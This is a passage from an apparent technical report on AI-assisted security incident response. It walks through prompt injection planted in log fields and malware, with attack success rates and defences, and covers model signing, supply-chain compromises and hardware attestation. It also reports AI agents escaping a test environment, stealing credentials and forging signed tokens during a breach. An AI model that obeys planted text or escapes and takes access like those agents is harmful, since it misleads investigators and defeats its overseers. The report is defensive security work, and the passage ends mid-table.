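Summaries were the most vulnerable output, and the failures were hard to spot. The model left the attack out or described it so mildly that a reader would see no need to act. It almost never called a malicious entry harmless outright, so software that watched for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

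These rates are for single entries. A break-in usually leaves many, and one correct alarm may be enough to reveal the intrusion. If an intruder left ten entries and each had an independent 68% chance of passing as harmless, all ten would pass about 2% of the time. But wording that fools a model in one entry will probably fool it again in similar entries. And when a model summarizes a batch of entries, text in one can affect what it reports about the others.

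Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found higher success rates. They tested three production models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average with no special defences. Combining input filtering, stronger prompts and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%. They also split the planted text across several entries so that a filter checking each entry separately would find nothing wrong, and these attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time.

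### Tests on working systems, and real malware

In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, showed that such an attack takes little effort. He asked three different models to summarize one log entry each. He got a model to report a false source address by putting text in the user agent of a web request, and again by putting text in the username of an attempted login to a remote-access service. Neither summary showed that the address had been changed.

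His last test used a failed Windows login. Documentation he had found online gave a 20-character limit for the username, but he sent 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain name. Windows recorded all 240, which left ample room for instructions. The planted text made the attempt appear to come from a payroll computer, and the model recommended investigating that false address, so responders who followed its advice would have investigated the wrong machine.

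He reported the missing limit to Microsoft before publishing this test. According to LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*, Microsoft's security response centre decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That was arguably reasonable, since Windows had accurately recorded what a visitor typed, and a shorter limit would have left the web server and many other sources open. But the decision leaves customers to deal with the problem at the point where a model reads the log.

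Synthetic tests omit the processing in a real log platform, which may cut fields short or reformat them before any model reads them. This could destroy planted text or leave it intact. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON 34 poster from Salesforce, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a real company's working log platform, and tested whether text in each one reached the agents and steered them. He writes in the abstract that attackers could suppress detections, start decoy investigations, prevent an agent from reaching any conclusion, or direct its tools, but he gives no rates for these effects there.

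*The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson's Microsoft poster at the same conference, describes a triage agent tested with one altered piece of evidence per trial. Changing a single field under an attacker's control could change the agent's verdict while its written reasoning remained coherent. An analyst who checked only whether the explanation made sense would probably approve the verdict. Wilson recommends watching first for alerts that an agent closes silently.

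Criminals and spies have begun to try this too. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a malware sample containing a crude attempt to override the model's instructions, which failed against some models. A year later the attempts were more elaborate. SentinelOne's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a program for spying on Apple computers, which the company attributes with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program carries 38 fake system messages designed to make an AI agent "doubt its own session", as the researchers put it (quoted in Paganini, 2026), and abandon the analysis. Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports spyware padded with text about nuclear and biological weapons, apparently so that a model would refuse to read further. The danger in both attacks is more that the model will stop its analysis than that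 it will reach a wrong conclusion. The weapons text has no effect on conventional scanning software, which could still detect the spyware.

### Evidence that models resist false claims

False evidence planted by an attacker does not always mislead a model. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known security flaw, and added false comments, such as a claim that a security team had already approved the code. Thornton tested eight models, from Claude Opus 4.6 to a small open-weight model that found only 53% of the flaws without any comments. The effect of the false comments on detection rates ranged from a drop of about four percentage points to a rise of five, and no change was statistically significant. More elaborate comments, which invented reviewers or cited real standards, were no more effective.

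Thornton suggests that models have learned from real software, where comments often don't match the code. He also thinks that resistance depends on whether the task has an answer the model can verify. In his tests, the model could check the false comment against the flawed code beside it. The rhinoceros demonstration fits this explanation, because gemma-4-12b accepted the note when it could not see the photographs and rejected it when it could. A model reading logs often has less to check against. If planted text describes a scan as authorized, the log may contain nothing that contradicts it.

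His comments were also fixed in advance, and he excluded attackers who revise their wording after seeing how a model responds. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested such attackers against four AI systems that look for flaws in code, and found that a fixed false claim succeeded at most 17.3% of the time, while adapted claims succeeded more than 90%. Their attacker could run the system privately and read its explanations. An intruder usually can't do that with a victim's own tool, but could practise on the same open-weight model or commercial product. An intruder reading the responders' chat channel might also see the model's summaries there.

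Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) began with real scripts that users had filled with thousands of lines assuring any AI reader that the code was safe. Its researchers added similar notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. With as few as 20 notices, one of the cheaper models detected 67% of the scripts instead of 90%. When the notices made up less than 1% of a file, the average detection rate fell from 67% to 53%. When they made up more than a quarter, the models treated them as a warning sign and flagged 99% of the scripts.

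File size mattered more than any of this. The models caught nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, with or without the notices, because the larger files hid a few malicious lines among thousands of harmless ones. An intruder who can generate many log entries may be able to hide the same way without deceiving the model.

### Defences and what they cost an investigator

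The least disruptive defence is to mark the evidence as untrusted. The lab can do this in the prompt or, more dependably, with software that puts labels around everything the model reads. Investigators lose almost nothing, because the model still reads every word. Breitinger and colleagues cite a marking method that cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%, though an attacker who learns a fixed marking scheme can forge the marks. In Thornton's tests, a warning to distrust comments reduced the number of flaws that models missed because of comments from 14 to 4. In Pandey and Bhujang's summaries, labels reduced the success rate of context manipulation only from 96% to 75%. Marking can show a model where a statement came from, but the model must still use the statement as evidence and judge whether it is true.

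An organization can also separate the model that reads the evidence from the component that acts on it. The model has no tools, and the component that disables accounts or isolates machines never sees the raw evidence. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) presents a related design, which puts fixed checks like those described earlier between an AI analyst and the systems it could change.

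Strictly separating the model that reads evidence from the component that acts makes an agent less flexible. An agent is useful to an investigator largely because it can read one file and decide from its contents which to open next, and the separation puts a person or a fixed procedure into every such step. The reading model's output may include the attacker's words if it is free text, but limiting it to account names and fixed verdicts leaves out details and doubts that the investigator could use. In either case, a wrong verdict still gets through, so if the reading model reports an intruder's account as harmless, the acting component will leave the account alone.

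Another option is to keep the attacker's words away from the model by having a conventional program extract the time, source address and result of each request and pass on only those. This would have blocked LevelBlue's attacks, because the false instructions were in the user agent, the username and the domain name. But investigators often need the fields this leaves out. An attempt to break into a database through a web form shows up in the requested address or the submitted data. When an intruder smuggles data out through domain lookups, much of the evidence is in the domain names. On a phone full of messages, almost all the evidence is text that people wrote. Passing on only the extracted fields therefore works better for a first pass over three million log lines than for a close reading of the forty that matter.

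Filters that remove only suspicious passages lose less information, though they can still remove something useful. Cloudflare recommends stripping comments from code before a model reads it. When Thornton tried this, the detection rate of one model, DeepSeek Chat, fell from 93% to 89%, apparently because the comments had been helping it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru had better results with a separate model that removed only the claims nobody could verify from the code. Fewer than 3% of attacks then got through. In an investigation, the planted text is also evidence. It suggests that the intruder expected an AI to read it, and its wording may link one break-in to another. A filter should therefore set such passages aside for a person to read and leave the original record intact.

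Removing write and network access is the most dependable way to keep planted text from causing actions. This matters most for agents that can run programs, because log text can try to make them execute commands, an attack that *LogJack* (2026) tests. If the model had had only the read-only connection to Autopsy, it could not have written the false error log or made the outbound request, but it would still have given the false answer about the rhinoceroses.

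Examiners give the model extra tools so that it can save its findings outside the chat window, extract a file for closer study or look up what an unfamiliar record means. The agent in the demonstrations could do none of these without them. Breitinger and colleagues suggest a purpose-built writing tool that is confined to one case folder and limited in size, and firewall rules that allow only the local services a lab needs, such as licence servers. They put less faith in approval prompts. The software they used asks the examiner before each tool call by default, but one click allows every later call.

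They also propose testing the whole setup before using it on real evidence. The lab plants a harmless instruction in a test case and checks whether the model, with its actual prompts and tools, follows it. Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that the test should include false authority and imitated structure as well as crude overrides. It should also include a false claim with no instruction in it. The lab can score the response to that claim only by comparing it with what the lab knows is on the disk.

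## Provenance: establishing which model the organization has

Provenance is the record of where a model or program came from and who has changed it. When a lab tests its setup with planted text, the result is useful later only if the lab is still running the model it tested. The company that found the 2 a.m. sign-in has the same concern, because the comparison that favoured an open-weight model on isolated machines holds only if the model file is the one the company chose.

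### What each kind of record proves

A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different result. Nobody has publicly shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest. If a team computes the digest of its model file and gets the same 64 characters it recorded in March, it has the same file it had then, but the digest doesn't show who made the file.

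A model is usually a folder of several files, so a team needs a digest for each file or one for the whole list. Computing digests during the download adds little time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, tested this on 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. It added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%.

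A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular private key signed a specific digest. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the digest, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the digest.

The current standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that the signing program lists every file in the release with its digest, then signs the list. The files can include the weights (the model's parameters), the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. If anyone changes a listed file, verification fails.

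Whoever checks a signature must already know who should have signed, because a program that accepted any valid signature would accept the attacker's own. IBM's *Signature verification*, a set of instructions for its Granite models, tells users to confirm that the signature belongs to a specific IBM email address. Kliukovkin adds that an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older version that the publisher really did sign, or a different model from the same publisher. The check should therefore specify the model and version as well as the signer. It must also reject a model that has no signature, since the attacker can delete the signature file.

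A private key that is used for years can be stolen at any point in that time. Sigstore, an open-source signing system that OMS supports, instead issues a certificate that names the signer and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the system then stores the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a record of signing events that others can monitor. A publisher that monitors the log can notice a signature it never made, so a rogue employee cannot quietly release a model in the company's name. The log doesn't prevent bad signatures, and it helps only if someone checks it. Kliukovkin notes that checking these short-lived certificates requires a connection to public services, so isolated machines need ordinary keys or certificates that the team stored beforehand.

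A build record describes how a file was built from its source material. The main framework for these records is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record includes the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and the digests of the components that went in. The record can show that a program for running models came from the publisher's usual build system, but not what happened to the file afterward. Neither SLSA nor Sigstore records which site delivered the file, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

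An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its base model and training datasets, and details such as its licence. In practice, these lists have large gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2.94 million public models on Hugging Face and generated bills of materials for 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the required fields, but information about limitations and responsible use was sparse or missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1.92 million models, 29.6% had a named base model and only 7.1% had declared training datasets.

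A bill of materials is also only a claim by the publisher. Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that the common formats CycloneDX and SPDX provide no cryptographic proof of a model's lineage. But even an incomplete list helps a company that has to find every system containing a bad component after a compromise. Google (2025) suggests that signed, machine-readable records could automate a significant part of that work.

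A model could have all five records in order and still perform poorly or be unsafe. Signing the small open-weight model in Thornton's tests would not have helped it find more flaws. A signature would also be valid if someone had put a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present) into the model before the publisher signed it.

### Signed models and compressed copies

Nobody appears to have published a current count of signed models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM has signed Granite models, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to add signing to Kaggle, Google's model hub. Signed models are probably a small share of the total, since Hugging Face alone hosts nearly three million public models. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain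 Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release. The standard's reference software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labelled "alpha" in its October 2025 release. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that mandates increase the number of signatures, so adoption may depend largely on what the hubs require.

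A company that does find a signature may be running a different file from the one that was signed. Publishers sign the full-size weights, but these need expensive hardware, so many users download a quantized copy, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. A third party usually makes that copy and can sign it, but that signature proves only who published the copy, not that it is faithful to the original.

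Anyone could check a third party's compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing digests, if they knew exactly how the third party had done it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantized models, and found that none recorded enough information to repeat the process.

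This is evidence of poor record-keeping but only weak evidence of tampering. Liu and Tsai took four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, supplied the missing settings, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. They also found that the same inputs can produce different bytes on different kinds of processor, so a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone cheated. A company can avoid the problem if, before any incident, it compresses the signed original itself and records the digest of the result.

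### Day two of a breach

Suppose the company with the suspect sign-in system decides on the second day to read its logs with an open-weight model. In March, an engineer downloaded a 140-gigabyte model, computed its 64-character digest, wrote the digest on a card and locked the card in a safe. The disk holding the model has been in a cupboard since then. A colleague suggests downloading the model again now, because the hub's page also shows a digest to check the new copy against.

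Suppose both comparisons succeed. The match with the card shows that the file on the disk hasn't changed since March, because an intruder who got in last week might have altered the disk but could not have rewritten the card. The match with the hub's digest shows only that the download arrived complete. Someone who replaced the model on the hub could also replace the digest, or the hub may compute a new one automatically, so a match gives the team no information about whether anyone has tampered with the hub.

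| What could have gone wrong | Stored copy, digest in the safe | New download, digest from the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Disk fault or incomplete download | Detected | Detected |
| Intruder altered the company's stored copy | Detected | Not affected |
| Someone replaced the model on the hub after March | Not affected | Missed |
| Team used a lookalike page during the breach | Not affected | Missed |
| Intruder controls the computer that computes the digest | Missed | Missed |
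| Model was already bad in March | Missed | Missed |

Like the script that checks the model's findings, the program that computes the digest should run on one of the isolated machines.

The stored copy also depends on how careful the engineer was in March. But the engineer had time then to check the publisher's signature, compare digests from two places and test the model, and other users have since had months to report a problem. A bigger drawback is the copy's age, since a newer model might read the logs better. Checking the stored copy is probably faster than downloading a new one. In Kliukovkin's tests on a modest cloud disk, computing the digest of 140 gigabytes in a separate pass took about 20 minutes, while downloading the same amount from a store on the same machine took 37.

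A company with no stored copy can still check the model without relying on the hub's page. It could phone another organization that downloaded the model months ago and ask for the digest. It could also check the publisher's signature. If the publisher's signing key is secure and kept away from the hub, an intruder at the hub can replace the file but cannot sign the replacement with that key. The company needs to use a source other than the hub to learn which key or identity to expect, because the intruder could change that information too.

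### A breach at the distributor

AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and carried out the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the company's published packages and container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run) as "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site), Hugging Face reported only that it had found "no evidence of tampering".

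Hugging Face reported that its own packages and images passed a check. For the models, it reported that investigators saw no signs of a change, so the value of that finding depends on how far they looked and what their logs could have captured. Hugging Face didn't explain its method for either. To verify millions of models the same way as its packages, it would have needed a trustworthy digest of each one from before the intrusion.

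The disclosure also came four days before OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. OpenAI later reported that the agents had found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users whose accounts could write to the platform. A change made through such an account could look like the publisher's own update. Neither company reported that the agents had altered a model this way. The agents did modify a private source repository at Hugging Face, but the change never reached a release.

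A company that had recorded a digest in March could settle the question for its own model by downloading the hub's current file and comparing its digest with the card. If the two differed, the company would still have to find out whether the publisher had issued an update.

OpenAI had a related problem in the July incident, when a trusted image name in its internal package store began returning substituted content, though OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it. Whoever controls the store can point a name at different content, but a request that also specifies the digest fails if the content has changed. The agents also obtained signing keys and used them to forge login tokens that OpenAI's systems accepted. The signature check worked as designed, but it could not distinguish the forged tokens from ones OpenAI had issued.

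### A fake model with a popular page

Attackers can also use a hub without breaking into it. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that its creator copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a loading program. On Windows, that program fetched malware that stole passwords and login sessions. The malicious code was in a function whose name suggested it checked the files' integrity.

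The repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names matching two auto-generated patterns. A hurried responder could easily have taken this popularity as evidence that the model was genuine. Checking the files' digests against those on the page would not have helped, because the files were exactly what the attackers had uploaded. Checking for OpenAI's signature would have exposed the fake if OpenAI had signed the real model.

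HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the files on a Windows machine to treat the machine as fully compromised and wipe it before logging into anything from it. A team already responding to a breach could lose one of the few computers it still believed to be clean.

### A scanner and a gateway

Two attacks in March 2026 came through tools that companies had installed on purpose. Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws, and many companies run it automatically whenever they build their own. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers stole a privileged access token from the project in late February. The maintainers disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced their credentials, but some old ones still worked. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), a public record of the compromise, adds that the replacement took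 several days, during which the attackers could have used a valid token to steal the new credentials.

On March 19 the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, where developers store and build software, to malicious code. They also used the project's automation account to publish a malicious release of the scanner. The altered add-on stole passwords and keys and then ran the real scan, so users saw normal results. Aqua Security removed the malicious files within about three hours, but the attackers got back in and published two more malicious images on March 22.

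Companies that requested the add-on by an affected version label ran the malicious code. Companies were safe if they had pinned the add-on to a clean version (requested that exact version by its full digest), according to the maintainers' advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*. GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside each redirected label, but Aqua Security warns users not to rely on the badge. A signature or build record might have been little help with the malicious release of the scanner, because the project's own automation published it and could have produced valid records for it too.

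The project's warnings to users were also vulnerable. The security company StepSecurity reported that the project's notice about the February incident disappeared during the second attack. A user who returned to the project's page to check whether Trivy was safe might have found no warning there.

On March 24 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to many different AI models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), its maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, which they used to scan LiteLLM for security flaws. The attacker apparently bypassed the normal release process and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The packages were available for about 40 minutes and contained code to steal cloud keys and database passwords. LiteLLM's official container image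 was unaffected because its build file specified exact package versions.

Build records would have been more useful with LiteLLM than with Trivy. The malicious packages did not come through LiteLLM's usual build system, so a customer that accepted only packages with a valid record from that system would have rejected them. In both cases the customer would have needed to set up the check before the attack, since few people would notice a bad package in 40 minutes.

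LiteLLM's maintainers then examined the last 20 versions and found no signs of compromise. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed the same versions. The project now signs its container images. It recommends fetching the public key from a fixed point in the project's history, which the user specifies by digest, so that an attacker cannot swap the key unnoticed. This works well for a company that recorded the digest earlier, but a new user who copies it from LiteLLM's website has to trust that the website hasn't been tampered with.

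### The files around the weights

To use a model, a company needs its weights, a program to load them, a runtime (the software that performs the model's calculations), configuration files, and often a gateway and connectors. In the fake OpenAI repository, the malware came through the loading program, so checking only the digest of the weights would have missed it.

The configuration files usually include a template, which arranges the analyst's question and the standing instructions in the form that the model expects. Someone who edited the template could add an instruction to every question without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* finds that the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, leaves the template open to attack. People often add or change templates after the publisher has signed. Signing the whole release, and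 checking all of it when the model runs, blocks the attack.

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes a model's behaviour, for example to make it better at reading firewall logs. It may come from a different publisher than the model, in which case the model's signature doesn't cover it. Training the model further or compressing it also creates new files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each such transformation requires a new digest and signature.

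The runtime, gateway and connectors are conventional software, so pinned digests and build records suit them well. They need the same care as the weights, because a malicious gateway could read every question an analyst asks, and a malicious connector could remove lines from the logs before they reach the model. Many such programs also fetch other packages during installation, so the engineer in the example should have stored a complete working installation in March and recorded digests for all of it. With only the weights in the cupboard, the team would have to download everything else on day two.

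A digest describes a file as it was when someone computed the digest. Kliukovkin's proposed design checks the files once, before the model starts, so it would miss any changes that another program with access to the same storage could make afterwards. With a hosted model, the customer never receives the files, so it can't compute a digest. Sharif notes that no production system signs individual answers in a way that shows which model version produced them.

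## Attestation: establishing what is running, and where

A company can use a digest to check that a model file is the one it chose, but not to check the machine that loads the file. An intruder who controls that machine's operating system can change the model's answers before they reach the user, without altering the file. If the model is hosted, the customer can't examine the machine. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software a machine has loaded, can help a company check its own computers and, more recently, a provider's.

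### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware, the software built into the machine, loads a boot loader, which loads the operating system. In measured boot, each stage computes the digest of the next stage and records it before handing over control. The record goes into a register in a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). No program can set this register to a value of its choice. A program can only extend it:

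new value = hash of (old value joined with the measurement)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine loads a boot loader, B, and then an operating system, O. Writing H for the hash and ‖ for "joined with":

1. The firmware measures B and extends the register to r₁ = H(0 ‖ H(B)).
2. B measures O and extends the register to r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(O)).

If an intruder has replaced B, the firmware records the replacement's digest before the replacement runs. The false boot loader can then report a false digest for the operating system, but it can't erase the entry about itself, so r₂ doesn't match the expected value. To correct it, the intruder would have to find a further measurement that brings the register to that value, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts with a 256-bit hash. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also makes the firmware measure the boot loader again.

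Measured boot doesn't block anything. A machine with a false boot loader starts normally, and the wrong value goes unnoticed in the register until someone checks it. Nothing measures the firmware code that makes the first measurement, so that code is always in the trusted computing base (TCB).

### Remote attestation

A compromised machine could display any register value it liked, so the check has to happen elsewhere. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI on protected hardware, uses the standard terms: an attester makes claims about itself, and a relying party decides whether to believe them. The exchange has four steps:

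1. The verifier, acting for the relying party, sends the machine a random number that it has never used before.
2. The security chip signs the register values together with that number, using a private key that stays inside the chip.
3. The verifier checks the signature and confirms, from the manufacturer's certificate, that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The verifier compares the register values with the ones it expects.

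The random number stops an intruder from replaying a report that the machine signed before the breach.

Like the script that checks a model's findings, the verifier should run outside the suspect network, where the intruder can't edit it. Responders could run it on a clean laptop or use an outside service such as Microsoft's Azure Attestation, which checks a platform and the programs running on it. But if a company signs in to Azure through the system it suspects, the intruder may be able to change the service's settings too.

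Every firmware or operating system update changes the expected values, so a company also has to keep them current. Otherwise, a mismatch during a breach could mean either an intruder or an update that nobody recorded. A company can avoid this ambiguity by starting a machine from its known-good image after each update and storing the new values with its other digests.

### Extending attestation to a model

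On an ordinary rented server, the customer depends on much more than the model. BlindLlama's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* lists the hardware, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several customers), the operating system, the server code and the weights. Whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything in memory, including any logs the customer has sent for analysis.

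In confidential computing, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, so the hypervisor can't read it. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Large models run mainly on graphics chips, so NVIDIA has extended the protection to those. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the links between the processor and the graphics chip and between graphics chips. The verifier receives a signed report from the processor about the virtual machine and another from the graphics chip. The graphics chip releases its session keys only after both reports pass.

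These reports don't automatically cover the model, which loads after the operating system has started. To cover it, the operator can build the weights' expected digest into the measured software and have that software load only a file that matches. The customer also needs a connection that ends inside the protected machine. At startup, the machine can create an encryption key pair and include the public key's digest in its signed report. A customer who has checked the report and encrypts a log file with the public key knows that only the measured software can decrypt it.

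This used to be too slow to be attractive. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% on NVIDIA's B200 chips with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with standard software that lacked their adjustments. They work for Confidential.ai, which benefits from a low figure, and they assumed the hardware was secure.

### What a customer can check in 2026

A company can now rent hardware that supports attestation and run its own open-weight model on it. Microsoft has made virtual machines with Intel TDX generally available in two regions in the western United States. Google Cloud offers TDX machines whose software a customer can verify before sending them sensitive data. According to a summary in thenote.app's *Verifiable, private AI*, Google also rents confidential machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 chips. With this approach, the company decides what software runs and knows which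 measurements to expect, but it must have the software image ready before the incident.

Other firms also run the model. Phala's *Confidential AI Models* advertises hosted open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, with an attestation report and a signed receipt for each response. If the service works as described, it is an exception to Sharif's remark that no production system ties an individual answer to a model version. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building confidential services for production use.

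A measurement is only useful to a customer who knows what software it stands for. If a provider publishes its source code and exact build instructions, outsiders can read the code, build it and compute the expected measurement themselves. *OpenPcc* (2026) finds the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify because Google has released neither the source nor a program file to inspect. Customers of such a closed service can learn at most whether the software has changed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains how isolation and attestation could protect both a customer's data and a provider's weights, but *OpenPcc* describes it as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation.

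Outside checks have found gaps in services that offer attestation. *Is private inference real yet?*, a page that publishes the results of automated checks, reports that the provider Venice's service responded that no attestation was available for one model whose name began with "e2ee" (end-to-end encrypted). A request about another model timed out after a minute. The gateway that forwards customers' requests at NEAR, another provider, had relied on an address list that the operator could rewrite. NEAR removed the list in spring 2026, and its gateway now verifies each machine before using it. The page still lists the gateway as a limitation and states that passing its checks doesn't establish end-to-end privacy.

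A responder with a strict verifier would also have lost access to the Venice models while those checks failed. Losing access may be right when the data is a disk full of customer records, but it is a serious drawback if the intruder is still copying files.

### Proof without special hardware

The large closed models are harder to check. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today cannot confirm which model answered them. A routing service could substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the response in transit.

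Anthropic and its academic partners have built FlashProve, a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them, and then supplies a proof with each answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) was about 19 megabytes, and a customer could check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving took about 72 times as much graphics-chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

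FlashProve runs at about 110 tokens a second on one chip, which is too slow for a whole investigation. Three million log lines at 50 tokens each would take almost 16 days. The forty lines that matter would take about 18 seconds, if the same rate applied to a longer request. The proof also wouldn't keep the logs secret from a provider that runs the prover itself. Anthropic's team doesn't promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

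### Physical attacks and other limits

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device, built from less than $1,000 of parts, between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time, so patterns in the traffic revealed secret keys, including one that signs Intel's attestation reports. The researchers could use that key to forge a report for a machine that had no protection. They could also undermine NVIDIA's protection, because it relies on the processor's report. A few weeks earlier, a team that included researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had used a $50 device to break Intel and AMD protections on older memory, in an attack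 called Battering RAM. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks.

A remote intruder can't attach a device to a provider's server, so these attacks matter mostly when the customer distrusts someone who can touch the machine. But once someone has extracted a signing key, they can use it to sign attestation reports for a computer anywhere. An attestation report doesn't include the machine's location, so the customer has to trust the cloud operator's claim that the server is in a guarded building. That may be why *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes confidential computing products as collaborations between chip makers and cloud operators. For confidential evidence, attestation can therefore remove the hypervisor and many of the provider's employees from the TCB, but not the chip maker or the people who can enter the building.

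Software with a serious flaw can still produce a correct measurement. If an intruder exploits the flaw an hour after startup, the register keeps its value, because it records only what the machine loaded. A verifier should therefore reject versions with known flaws even when their measurements match.

A correct measurement also does not show how the model will respond to its input. An attested copy of gemma-4-12b would have been just as likely to treat the false note about the rhinoceroses as true.

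### The analyst's laptop and accounts

Even if the model and server are verified, an intruder on the analyst's laptop can read the questions and answers, and could alter an account name before the analyst sees it. Measured boot may not reveal this, since a malicious browser extension can do both without modifying the operating system.

The intruder may not need the laptop. After someone logs in, the browser stores a session token so that the person doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without the password or the second login step, and changing the password doesn't always cancel the token. If employees reach the AI service through the company's sign-in system, an intruder who controls that system doesn't need the token either. In both cases, the conversation history would show which accounts the responders had found, which they had missed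 and what they planned to do next. A model's summary in a chat channel that the intruder can read might show the same things.

US government guidance on this is older than the AI tools. The *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), tell federal agencies to run security teams' systems separately from the rest of the organization's computers, to use hardened workstations for monitoring and response, and to notify the users of compromised machines by phone instead of email. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* recommends phone calls or other out-of-band communication (channels that don't pass through the systems under suspicion) so that attackers don't learn they have been discovered.

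The playbooks also warn against submitting malware samples to public analysis services, because the attacker may be watching for them. A conversation with a hosted model isn't public, but an attacker who has compromised the account can read it.

A clean workstation for using an AI tool could be a new laptop, or one that the team has wiped and reinstalled from a trusted copy. It shouldn't join the company's directory or use its sign-in system, and it should connect to the internet over a mobile network. The analyst uses it only for the response and logs in with a physical security key. The provider account should use an email address outside the company's mail system, since anyone who can read the mailbox can probably reset the password.

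It is better to open this account in advance. One that an analyst opens during a crisis will probably come with the provider's standard terms, without the limits on data storage that the company negotiated for its main account. The team could then escape the intruder but lose some confidentiality toward the provider. A second business account with the same contract and separate logins avoids this, if someone tests it occasionally.

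### Who can read the evidence

Clean workstations protect one end of the connection. The table compares who else might read the logs under three arrangements.

| Possible reader | Ordinary hosted model | Hosted model on attested hardware | Own model on isolated machines |
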